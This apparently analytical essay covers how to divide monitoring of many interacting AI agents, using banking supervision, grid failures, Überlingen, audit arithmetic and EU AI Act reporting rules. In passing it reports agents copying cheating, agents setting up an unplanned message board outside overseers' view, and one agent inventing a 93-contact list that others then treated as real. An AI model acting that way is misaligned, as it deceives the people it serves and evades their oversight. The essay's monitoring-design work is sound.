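The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated in about 70 countries. Its Luxembourg holding company owned two main banks, one incorporated in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. Managers ran much of the business from London.

Each authority supervised only part of the group. Luxembourg was responsible for the bank incorporated there, although it did nearly all its business elsewhere. The Cayman Islands were responsible for the other bank. The Bank of England supervised the branches in Britain but relied on Luxembourg as the home supervisor. The holding company was not itself a bank, so no banking supervisor had to examine the group as a whole. Until 1987, different firms audited the two banks, so the evidence about dealings between them was split between auditors as well as countries.

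Supervisors knew that such structures were dangerous. When the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano collapsed in 1982, neither Italy nor Luxembourg accepted responsibility for its Luxembourg holding company. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from major economies, responded in 1983 by endorsing consolidated supervision, in which one authority examines a banking group's worldwide business as a whole. But the principle had no legal force, and BCCI had no natural home authority to apply it.

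In the late 1980s, supervisors from Luxembourg, Britain, Spain and Switzerland formed a college to exchange information about BCCI, and others joined later. The college could give its members a fuller picture of the bank, but it didn't make any of them responsible for supervising the whole group.

By 1990, BCCI's auditors had told supervisors of serious concerns, but the supervisors still hoped to reorganise the bank. The Bank of England ordered a deeper investigation in March 1991. In June the auditors reported fraud on a very large scale, and on 5 July authorities in several countries jointly closed BCCI. Early estimates put the losses at more than $10 billion, although liquidators recovered much of the money for creditors over the following years.

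Lord Justice Bingham's report on the British authorities' role, *Inquiry into the Supervision of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International* (1992), criticised the Bank of England for not pursuing the truth about BCCI vigorously enough and for relying too much on others. Divided supervision explains why nobody had the full picture for so long, but it doesn't excuse the slow response once serious warnings had arrived. BCCI also differs from the other cases because its managers deliberately hid what they were doing. A supervisor for the whole group might still have missed the fraud, though it would have had the duty to look and more of the evidence to examine.

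In July 1992, the Basel Committee published four minimum standards for international banks:

- **One home supervisor.** An authority capable of consolidated supervision should supervise every international banking group.
- **Consent from both sides.** A bank that opens an establishment abroad should first have permission from both the host country and its home supervisor.
- **Access to information.** The home supervisor should have the right to gather information from the bank's foreign establishments.
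- **A power to refuse.** If these standards are not met, the host country may impose restrictions, including a ban on new establishments.

These standards went further than the college by making the home supervisor responsible for the whole group and giving it a right to the information needed to examine that group. They also let host countries keep out a bank whose home supervisor they did not trust. In 1995 the European Union added binding rules requiring its members to refuse to license a bank if its group structure prevents effective supervision.

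The record since then is mixed. In 1996, a working group of the Basel Committee and offshore supervisors was still proposing ways to overcome secrecy laws and other obstacles to sharing information across borders. Giving one authority responsibility for the whole does not help if the task exceeds its capacity. In 2008, the Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed after collecting large deposits in Britain and the Netherlands through branches that Iceland supervised. It had a clear home supervisor, but Iceland was too small to cope with the failure of banks that large.

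### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

These cases show how divided supervision can fail, but not how often it does. Investigators write reports about disasters, not about ordinary days when two coordinators exchange the right information. Ohio's grid had carried heavier loads under similar arrangements earlier that summer. The closest figure to a rate comes from Tang and colleagues, who attributed 20% of cloud incidents to interactions, but it covers only published incidents.

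The failures most similar to those of AI agents are the ones that did not depend on electricity or money. The leaders who repaired OpenAI's package store in July 2026 did not know what other staff had learned about the agents' message board, much as FirstEnergy's control room did not know what its technical staff had learned about the crashed computers. A stalled monitor is also dangerous in both settings, because people easily take a lack of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong. FirstEnergy's operators disbelieved AEP's telephone calls in part because they had received no alarms.

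Speed is an important difference. Operators in Ohio had an hour between the first major line failure and the uncontrolled blackout, and they spent much of it on the telephone. At the rate Anthropic measured in its job-queue experiment, a single agent would send more than 100,000 requests in that time. Overseers of a fast swarm would therefore need automatic limits. Grid engineers already use these, because no one could have responded by hand once lines began disconnecting within seconds of each other.

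But automatic responses can spread a failure as well as stop it. In 2003, many lines disconnected because their protective equipment responded to overloads as if they were short circuits, which spread the blackout. Amazon's health checker likewise removed healthy machines. Amazon's planned limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove seems a good model for automatic monitors of AI agents, which could otherwise shut down a whole swarm because of a shared false alarm.

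Another difference is that AI agents are often copies of one another. Companies usually run spare copies of a program in case one fails. This works well against separate hardware faults but less well against a shared design fault, as with Amazon's identical Enactors. The power companies in 2003 had different software, so AEP could still detect line failures after FirstEnergy's alarms stopped. Monitors that all run on the same language model would lack this protection. Unlike power stations, agents may also copy each other's conduct, as when cheating spread between neighbours in Vaid's experiments.

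Copying also makes correction easier, because a developer can correct every copy of a model at about the same time. It took two years to get a law that made the power grid's standards binding, and banking supervisors had to persuade each country separately. Agents from different companies would be harder to correct, since no single developer controls them all.

The comparison is weakest when agents create new channels between themselves. A power line takes years to build, and everyone concerned knows it exists. In 2003, engineers had a model of the eastern grid with more than 40,000 substation connection points and 55,000 lines and transformers. MISO's difficulty was keeping track of which known lines were working. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, set up their message board without anyone planning it. A joint procedure like the one MISO and PJM lacked would not have covered the board, because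 the people writing the procedure would not have known it existed. Tests of known connections have the same limitation. Overseers of AI agents would have to keep looking for new connections while the agents work, especially in any store, folder or queue that several agents can write to.

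## How should responsibility for watching many agents be divided?

Most companies should probably give each shared resource its own overseer, as well as having overseers for individual agents, and put the agents that interact most under the same overseer. A system-wide monitor and random audits can then look for harms that cross the remaining boundaries. Overlapping scopes also help, but they quickly become expensive, and they are dangerous unless everyone knows whose orders take priority. This advice rests mostly on arithmetic and evidence from other fields, because researchers have tested few parts of the arrangement on AI agents.

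### Six ways to draw the lines

The table shows six ways to divide responsibility for monitoring the shared database, which can serve 100 requests a second while ten teams each send 15 a second.

| Each monitor watches | Interaction harms it can catch | Interaction harms it tends to miss | What it finds at the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner's agents | Harms among that owner's agents | Harms that involve several owners | 15 requests a second, so no alarm |
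| One communication channel | Conflicts and repetition on that channel | Harms spread over several channels, or without messages | 150 if all teams use one connection, but 75 on each of two |
| One shared resource | Overload, conflicting changes, duplicate work | Harms that involve several resources | 150 |
| One type of harm | Known harms of that type, wherever they occur | Harms for which there is no specialist | 150 for a specialist in overload, nothing for one in privacy |
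| One group, with a system-wide monitor above | Whatever the groups' reports reveal together | Whatever the reports leave out | 150 if groups report their load, nothing if they report only alarms |
| One of several overlapping groups | Harms whose participants share a group | Harms with more participants than a group holds | 90 for any six teams, 105 for any seven |

Dividing responsibility by owner is the easiest to set up because the owner already has the logs and can stop the agents. It is still needed to catch misconduct by individual agents, such as the copied cheating in Vaid's experiments. Many companies start with this division, but it is the weakest one for catching interaction harms.

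Dividing responsibility by resource works well for detecting overloads and conflicting changes. A monitor at the database counts 150 requests a second regardless of how many teams send them, so it also catches the load from an eleventh team that has no monitor. It doesn't need to read the contents of the requests, which helps with confidentiality.

However, the company must define the resource by what it needs to protect. If each of the two backup servers had its own monitor, neither monitor would detect that both servers were down. The company needs an owner for "at least one working backup", which covers both servers. Some harms involve no shared resource that anyone inside the company controls. For example, the petrol stations whose software matched rivals' prices shared only a market.

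A channel monitor would have suited OpenAI's package store, but a list of channels written beforehand would probably have omitted it.

A system-wide monitor can be useful in a planned team, where a lead agent hands out the work. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* recommends watching the lead agent's trace because it contains every request sent to the other agents. A monitor reading that trace could notice that two agents had received the same job. Swarms that form by accident have no lead agent, so someone has to combine several logs to see what the whole group is doing.

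Reid and colleagues also recommend comparing the system's final output with the user's original task. This would catch a report whose sections contradict each other, but not a side effect outside the report, such as an overloaded database.

*LogAct* (2026) provides some evidence that one agent can usefully read several agents' logs. In the experiment, a coordinator and six other agents added type annotations (labels for the kinds of data a program handles) to a large body of code. In one configuration, a supervisor agent periodically read each agent's log and sent the agents useful information. This team did 17% more work with 41% fewer tokens than a team that only exchanged messages. Early on, the supervisor passed one agent's fixes for technical problems to the others, and later it helped them avoid working on the same files.

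A supervisor has to compare logs to notice duplicate work, so this is a mild case of combining split evidence. But the experiment measured efficiency, not how many harms the supervisor caught. A supervisor that spreads useful fixes could also spread a bad one.

### How many overlapping groups it takes

Suppose a company divides 100 agents into ten groups of ten, with one monitor for each group. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of agents. Each group contains 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so the ten groups contain 450. In the other 4,500 pairs, or 91%, the agents are in different groups and no monitor sees both. For sets of three agents, the share that no monitor sees in full rises to more than 99%, because only 1,200 of the 161,700 possible sets lie within one group.

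The company could let groups overlap until every pair is in some monitor's view. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a covering design. If a monitor can still watch only ten agents, a lower limit on the number of monitors follows from counting:

1. Each agent has 99 possible partners.
2. A monitor that watches an agent also watches nine others, so each agent needs at least 99 / 9 = 11 monitors.
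3. All 100 agents together need 100 × 11 = 1,100 places in monitors' views.
4. Each monitor offers ten places, so the company needs at least 110 monitors.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for triples. Any two agents have 98 possible third partners, and a monitor that watches both agents covers eight of them. Since 98 / 8 = 12.25, each pair needs at least 13 monitors. Each agent then needs at least 99 × 13 / 9 = 143 monitors, and the company needs at least 100 × 143 / 10 = 1,430. This minimum is called the Schönheim bound.

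The true numbers may be higher. With exactly 110 monitors, each pair of agents would have to share exactly one monitor, making the arrangement an affine plane of order 10. Clement Lam and colleagues completed a computer search in 1989 that ruled out such a plane. A simple arrangement that works divides the agents into 20 blocks of five and assigns one monitor to each pair of blocks. It takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 monitors, and 19 of them read each agent's log.

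Having each monitor watch more agents reduces the number of monitors needed much faster than assigning agents cleverly does. If a monitor can watch 50 agents, the company can form four blocks of 25 and assign a monitor to every two blocks. Six monitors then cover every pair of agents, and three of them read each log. But a monitor reading 50 agents' logs may miss more of what is in them, so the company should measure how well its monitors work with that many logs before relying on six.

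### Keeping close collaborators together

These counts treat all pairs as equally important, but most pairs of agents in a large company probably never affect each other. A division based on which agents actually interact can therefore do much better.

Herbert Simon explained why this often works in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system "nearly decomposable" if interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. One of his examples is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within each room. If temperatures start out uneven, they soon even out within each room, but differences between rooms last much longer. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and over time the rooms affect one another mainly through their average temperatures.

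This suggests that a group's own monitor should read detailed logs continuously, while a system-wide monitor, which watches interactions between groups, can often use totals and check them less often. This approach fails when groups that rarely interact can still affect each other suddenly, for example by overloading a shared database within seconds. The system-wide monitor therefore has to check fast-changing resources as often as a group's own monitor would.

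In a 1972 paper on dividing programs into modules, David Parnas warned about which parts to choose. He compared two designs for a program that produces an alphabetical index. The first had a module for each processing step, such as reading the text and sorting it. In the second, each module hid one design decision from the rest, such as how the program stores lines of text. Changing the storage method affected every module in the first design but only one in the second.

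A company that assigns one overseer to each step of a workflow may have the same problem as Parnas's step-by-step design. If the company changes how agents use the customer database, every overseer must adjust. If one overseer is responsible for all use of that database, the others often don't have to.

A small example shows how much the choice of groups matters. Agents A, B and C handle customer orders, and agents D, E and F manage warehouse stock. A, B and D come from one supplier, and C, E and F come from another. The company has two monitors that can each watch three agents, and it could group the agents by the work they share or by supplier. The table shows how many interactions would be between agents watched by different monitors under each grouping.

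| Pair | Interactions a day | Crossing if grouped by work (ABC, DEF) | Crossing if grouped by supplier (ABD, CEF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| B and C | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| D and E | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| D and F | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| E and F | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| C and D | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B and E | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **210** | **10 (5%)** | **140 (67%)** |

Both divisions use two monitors with three agents each, but grouping by supplier leaves 14 times as many interactions outside both monitors' view. Six agents can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the company could check them all. For large numbers of agents, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best division, but engineers have long used approximate methods for similar problems, such as dividing electronic circuits.

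The company should weight interactions by the harm they could do as well as by how often they happen. Suppose the six daily interactions between C and D are large purchases, each with 50 times the potential harm of an ordinary interaction. Those six then count as 300 ordinary interactions, and the weighted total rises to 504. Grouping the agents by work now leaves 304 of that total outside either monitor's view. The best division puts C, D and E together and leaves 119 outside.

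Reid and colleagues recommend building a graph of how information flows between agents, which could supply such figures. A graph of messages alone would still omit agents that affect each other without communicating. Ten teams could overload a database without exchanging a message, so the graph should include shared resources as well as agents.

### Random audits across boundaries

A company that cannot watch every boundary can check a random sample of what crosses it. If a harm involves n cross-boundary interactions and an auditor checks each with probability p, the probability of checking at least one of them is

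1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each interaction has an independent 1% chance of being audited, the probability of auditing at least one interaction involved in a harm is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% when the harm involves 300 interactions, 26% when it involves 30, and 1% when it involves only one. Random audits therefore suit harms that build up slowly or recur, but usually miss a single accident.

An auditor may also sample a harmful interaction without recognising the harm. If it recognises the problem in only one of every five harmful interactions it checks, the 95% falls to 45%. When evidence is split, a single interaction may look entirely normal however carefully someone reads it.

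Auditors can often catch harms that span several agents by sampling whole cases instead of separate interactions. Suppose two agents in different groups sometimes order the same part twice, and each order looks routine. An auditor who samples 1% of orders has a 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% chance of seeing both orders for a given duplicated part. An auditor who samples 1% of parts and reads every order for each has a 1% chance, for about the same amount of reading. If the agents duplicate orders for 300 parts, the chance of finding at least one duplicate is 3% when sampling orders and 95% when sampling parts.

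The auditor must know what to group by. Grouping orders by part reveals duplicate orders, but not ten emails to the same customer. A company could change the grouping each week, using customers, files or short periods of time, to give the auditor a better chance of finding different kinds of harm. Audits happen after the event, so fast harms still need automatic limits.

### When more watchers leave more to each other

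Overlap between monitors can weaken responsibility. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that adding guards at American nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) lists the three mechanisms behind that warning: guards can fail together from a common cause, they can shirk because they expect others to do the work, and the organisation can overcompensate by taking more risks because it feels well protected.

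The benefit of adding guards depends heavily on the strength of the shirking effect. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) explains that in Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard would multiply the others' effectiveness by a fixed factor, such as 0.85 or 0.95. The table gives the probability that at least one guard succeeds, assuming they succeed or fail independently.

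| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each multiplied by 0.85 | Each multiplied by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second guard helps under all three assumptions, but adding a sixth is disastrous under one and makes almost no difference under the other two. Bunn points out that no public data showed which assumption was right. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but its results also depend on its assumptions.

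When a company adds more software monitors, the people who receive their alarms may put in less effort. If 11 monitors read each agent's log and several send the same alarm to different teams, each team may assume another is dealing with it. The remedy is to name one overseer who must respond to each alarm, even if many monitors can raise it.

### Two orders at Überlingen

Overseers can also issue contradictory orders. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. The official German report, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), describes how the Tupolev's crew received opposite instructions from two safety systems.

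Air traffic controllers in Zurich were responsible for keeping the planes apart. Each plane also carried TCAS, an automatic system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision is close. The TCAS units in two planes coordinate, so that one crew should climb while the other descends. The planes were flying at the same altitude on crossing paths:

1. At 43 seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend.
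2. About seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
3. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already started down, and its commander decided to follow the controller.
4. The controller, unaware of the TCAS instructions, repeated the order to descend and then turned to another plane.
5. At 13 seconds before the collision, the Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but the controller did not hear them.

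Either system could probably have separated the planes if both crews had followed it. The BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. Having a second overseer therefore probably made the outcome worse, even though the controller was trying to correct a real danger.

The rules were unclear about whether pilots should follow TCAS or air traffic control when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the main system for avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. In October 2002 the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's order. ICAO adopted that priority in November 2003, according to *Überlingen*, an article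 on the website of the aviation company MiGFlug.

Giving TCAS priority made sense because it had better information in the final seconds. It recalculated the danger every second and coordinated the two planes' responses. The controller's radar picture updated every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

Agents could also receive contradictory orders. Suppose the overseer of an overloaded database tells a team to slow its agents down. The team's monitor then notices that jobs are late and starts more agents. Each response is sensible given what that overseer can see, but together they make the overload worse. The company should decide beforehand that the database's overseer has priority during an overload, and should tell the team's monitor whenever that overseer issues an order.

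Überlingen also had a responsibility gap. A control centre in Karlsruhe received an automatic warning of the conflict more than two minutes before the collision. Its staff tried to telephone Zurich 11 times but could not get through, and the rules required them to coordinate with Zurich before acting outside their own area. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but the BFU judged that this would very probably not have prevented the collision.

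### One central overseer or many

A single central overseer would avoid contradictory orders and could in principle see every interaction. The Zurich controller had that kind of sole responsibility and was overloaded. A colleague had gone to rest, as was the custom on quiet nights, leaving the controller to cover several jobs at two workstations. In the minutes before the collision, the controller concentrated on a delayed plane at the other workstation while trying to use a faulty telephone system. The BFU blamed the air navigation company's management for tolerating this staffing practice for years.

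Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each human reviewer and tracking signs of strain, such as how long requests wait for approval. If the load is too high, the company should slow the agents down, pause less important work or add reviewers. An overseer who must keep up with whatever the agents produce is not protected from overload.

Central oversight also concentrates the effects of a breakdown. Suppose each monitor is out of service 1% of the time. With one central monitor, all agents are unwatched 1% of the time. With ten separate monitors that fail independently, at least one is out of service about 10% of the time, but each failure exposes only a tenth of the agents. The average agent is unwatched 1% of the time either way. Central oversight has fewer but larger gaps, which is worse if causing the most serious harms requires many agents.

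Running several monitors protects less against errors than against a monitor breaking down, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

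Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying the best monitor from each of several suppliers may therefore provide less variety than it seems to.

The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often a second monitor misses a harm that the first one missed. In a more relevant test, Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A monitor could overlook an agent's mistake for the same reason.

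*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measures how often all the models in a set fail on the same question. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so all 15 failed on about one question in 63. If 15 models were each right only half the time but erred independently, all would fail on about one question in 33,000.

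These results are another reason for monitors not to decide by majority vote. A company can instead investigate whenever any one monitor raises an alarm, which catches problems that only one monitor notices but also produces more false alarms. The studies used exam questions, though, so the rates for monitors reading agents' logs could be quite different.

Using different sources of evidence may help more than using different models. In mid-2025, agents from several companies were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage. Reid and colleagues recount that OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, wasting more than eight hours each, although people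 repeatedly told them there was no list.

Using a mixture of models did not prevent the error. A monitor that compared the file with its supposed source could have exposed it, even if that monitor ran on the same model as one of the agents. A meter that counts database requests cannot repeat a language model's misreading of a log. Bisconti and colleagues call for varied signals, several independent ways of observing, and separate authority for different supervisors, but they have not tested this design.

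A mixed arrangement therefore seems better than either extreme. Local monitors can read detailed logs, and a central monitor can receive totals, records of changes to shared resources and a sample of cases that involve agents under different monitors. The central monitor then has less to read and holds fewer secrets. If it fails, the local monitors continue to catch misconduct by individual agents.

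### Owners for resources and new channels

However a company divides monitoring, each shared resource needs a named owner who can limit its use, or a responsibility gap would remain. The database's owner should be able to slow any team's agents once their combined total approaches 100 requests a second.

The owner also has to know whose agents are using the resource. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent a permanent identity linked to a named person accountable for it. The identity should distinguish copies of the same model. If ten teams connect to the database through one shared account, the owner can see the overload but cannot tell which agents to slow first.

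New channels need a default owner because agents can create them while they work. One team could own every channel that has no named owner, with a duty to investigate it and the power to close it until someone else takes responsibility. At OpenAI, a default owner would have had a clear duty to follow up when staff noticed the agents' message board, but could still have misjudged the danger.

Tests on AI agents support only some parts of this arrangement. *LogAct* tested a supervisor with access to several logs, but only for efficiency. Experiments by Patil and colleagues give some support to sharing question histories, and several teams have tested gates that enforce limits on individual agents. The case for grouping agents by interaction, auditing whole cases and appointing default owners still rests on reasoning and experience with other systems.

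Companies must also revise the division as the number of agents grows. If 100 agents become 200 and each group still holds ten, the number of pairs rises from 4,950 to 19,900, and the share of pairs whose agents are in different groups rises from 91% to 95%. Reviewing the division on fixed dates may be too slow when agents can start other agents. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many such agents can run at once and how many resources they can use. When a company reaches that limit, it would be a good time to redraw the groups before allowing more agents.

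## Who watches when the agents belong to different organisations?

When agents from different organisations interact, usually nobody watches the whole interaction. Each organisation can read its own agents' logs and stop its own agents, but it needs other parties' agreement to do more. The law does little to fill this gap because it mostly assigns duties to a single company for a single AI system. Proposals to connect the separate overseers are at an early stage, and there is no agreement on whether one authority should be in charge.

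### A price that two buyers drive up

Suppose two building firms each need 500 heat pumps. A wholesaler has 1,000 in stock, enough for both, and ships first to whoever offers more. Each firm has a purchasing agent that may pay up to €4,000 a pump and, when outbid, offers 2% more than its rival. The offers start at €2,000. After 35 increases the best offer is 2,000 × 1.02³⁵ ≈ €4,000, and the agents stop. If each firm pays its last offer, together they spend almost €2 million more than they needed to.

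Neither agent exceeds its limit, so neither firm's monitor raises an alarm. Each log shows a rising price, which could equally well come from a real shortage. The table shows what each party could learn and do.

| Party | Records it holds | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Each building firm | Its own agent's instructions, reasoning and offers | Its own agent |
| Each agent's supplier | Perhaps the same records, depending on the contract | Access to its own software |
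| The wholesaler | Every offer from both agents, but not their instructions | The bidding |
| A competition authority | Nothing until it starts to investigate | Unlawful conduct, usually much later |

The evidence is split among the firms. The wholesaler has the best view of the bidding but profits from it and has no duty to intervene, which leaves a responsibility gap. As with the German petrol stations, a competition authority would probably find nothing to punish.

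A similar spiral occurred on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers used pricing programs that tracked each other's prices (Baronchelli, 2026, *Who governs the swarm?*). A biologist eventually found an out-of-print textbook they were selling listed at $23,698,655.93. That price was obviously a mistake, but a price that had only doubled would be much easier to overlook.

### Three tiers of governance

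How much anyone can do about the heat pumps depends on the rules the two agents share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers, based on the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. If both building firms belonged to one group, its managers could read both logs and stop both agents. A company can easily assume it is in this tier when it isn't. For example, a customer-service system built for people becomes part of a larger system as soon as a customer sends an agent to use it.

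Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept common rules that they negotiate themselves or that a marketplace sets. The organisations can also be teams or divisions of one company. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because two national regulators work within one international framework.

In *open environments*, agents meet without any common authority. The heat pump agents would be in this tier if they emailed the wholesaler. Here, a firm can restrict its own agent to narrow tasks, limit its spending and treat every other agent as untrustworthy. It can also adopt voluntary standards, but these bind only those who adopt them.

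| Control | One organisation | Several under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop both agents | The organisation | The operator of the shared environment, if the rules allow it | Nobody |
| Read both logs | The organisation | Whoever the participants have agreed may do so | Nobody, unless both owners volunteer them |
| Test the agents together | The organisation | The participants jointly | Nobody, though each owner can test against simulated agents |
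| Reverse a deal | The organisation | The operator or an arbitrator, if the rules provide for it | The other party, or a court |

An ordinary mistake can be harder to correct when the agents involved belong to different organisations. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company mistakenly authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then cuts the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period, or a rule that both agents confirm the terms before committing, would give someone time to notice the mistake.

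When several companies' agents draw on a shared resource, one company's limits on its own agents may also be useless, because they may only leave more for the others. Reid and colleagues therefore make whoever runs the shared environment responsible for quotas and automatic pauses. In the heat pump example, a marketplace could suspend bidding when two accounts have outbid each other ten times in a minute.

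### Risks that fall to nobody

Some controls for open environments have no obvious owner. Reid and colleagues describe several such gaps for policymakers, although they make no policy recommendations.

Nobody can halt agents across several platforms at once, and this is the most serious gap for fast accidents. Stock exchanges pause trading after sharp price falls, and software registries can withdraw a faulty release. But no standards body has brought the operators of agent platforms together to plan a joint halt. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other companies' business.

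The operator of a marketplace can look for patterns across all its participants, but on the open internet no platform sits between the agents, so nobody can see all of them. Monitoring there would have to combine partial records from volunteers, and methods for this are at an early stage.

Agents also lack a widely trusted issuer of identities. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free automated service that issues the certificates websites use for secure connections. It became almost universal, but agents have no equivalent, and no single party has both the standing and the funding to build one.

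The main thing missing in all three cases is an institution. The technical components exist or have close equivalents in finance and internet security, so more research alone would probably not close these gaps.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains some of the most detailed legal duties for AI systems. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or puts its own name on it, from the *deployer*, which uses it. The Act bans certain harmful practices and sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of power networks.

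Most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The postponed rules include the duties along the supply chain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one, puts its own name on one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The July amendments allow fines for breaching this duty, but *Article 25* also protects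 trade secrets and confidential business information.

These duties connect companies along one supply chain, so they would help a firm that builds a product on another firm's agent. The two building firms, whose agents happened to meet, are customers in separate chains, so Article 25 gives neither a right to information about the other's agent.

### Who must report an incident

Buying heat pumps is not a high-risk use, so nobody would have to report the price rise under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. To see how the reporting rules would work, suppose instead that two safety agents from different providers protect neighbouring parts of a power network. Each relieves its own line by shifting load to the other's, until both lines disconnect.

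The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out what must follow:

1. Each provider reports to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents.
2. The provider investigates its system without delay. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has told the authorities.
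3. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of the report.
4. National authorities notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act is written for one provider and one system. The duty to report depends on a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between "the AI system" and the incident. When an incident involves two providers' agents, a provider that reads only its own log might conclude that its agent worked as designed and the other agent caused the failure. Both providers should probably report anyway, because the Act's definition, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, includes incidents to which a system leads "directly or indirectly". But Article 73 gives neither provider access to the other's records. A national authority or the Commission would be the first to see both providers' evidence together,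 and only if someone there compared the reports.

Some agents that could cause the same accident would not be covered. The July amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems meant only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience. An agent that schedules a building's heating to save money would therefore probably not count as high-risk. Yet thousands of these agents could overload a network by turning on the heating at the same time when the price falls.

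Sources disagree about when the reporting duty starts. Article 73 is outside the postponed part of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates, in 2027 and 2028. The difference probably matters little in practice, because the duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet.

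Another duty is already in force. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the Commission. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Office's reporting form makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This duty also applies to one provider and its model. It would work best if all the agents in an accident ran on the same model, since one company might then hold most of the evidence.

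### Two supervisors for one interaction

The July amendments also changed who enforces the Act. The AI Office now has sole authority over systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office's role has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and some systems of police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

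The two purchasing agents could fall on opposite sides of this boundary. One building firm might use an agent from the company that made the underlying model, while the other uses an agent that a software firm built on another company's model. The AI Office would then supervise the first agent's provider, and a national authority would supervise the second's. A national authority that suspects a breach by a provider under the AI Office's supervision can ask the AI Office to investigate, but the AI Office may take up to four months to answer.

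Once it acts, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, demand access to an AI system and order a company to preserve data. However, it may use the evidence it gathers with these powers only to enforce the AI Act. A competition authority investigating heat pump prices would probably have to collect the same logs itself.

Incident reports can also fail to reach the country where the harm happened. When a provider of a high-risk system reports an incident to the AI Office, the Office must inform the authority of the country where the provider is based. The European Union text does not require it to inform the country where the incident occurred, if that is different.

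### Rules in the United States, Britain and Singapore

No federal statute in the United States deals specifically with harms from interacting agents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It defines those incidents by what happens with a developer's own models, so it has the same limitation as the European rules. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an initiative on voluntary standards for AI agents, which includes work on identity and on how agents operate together.

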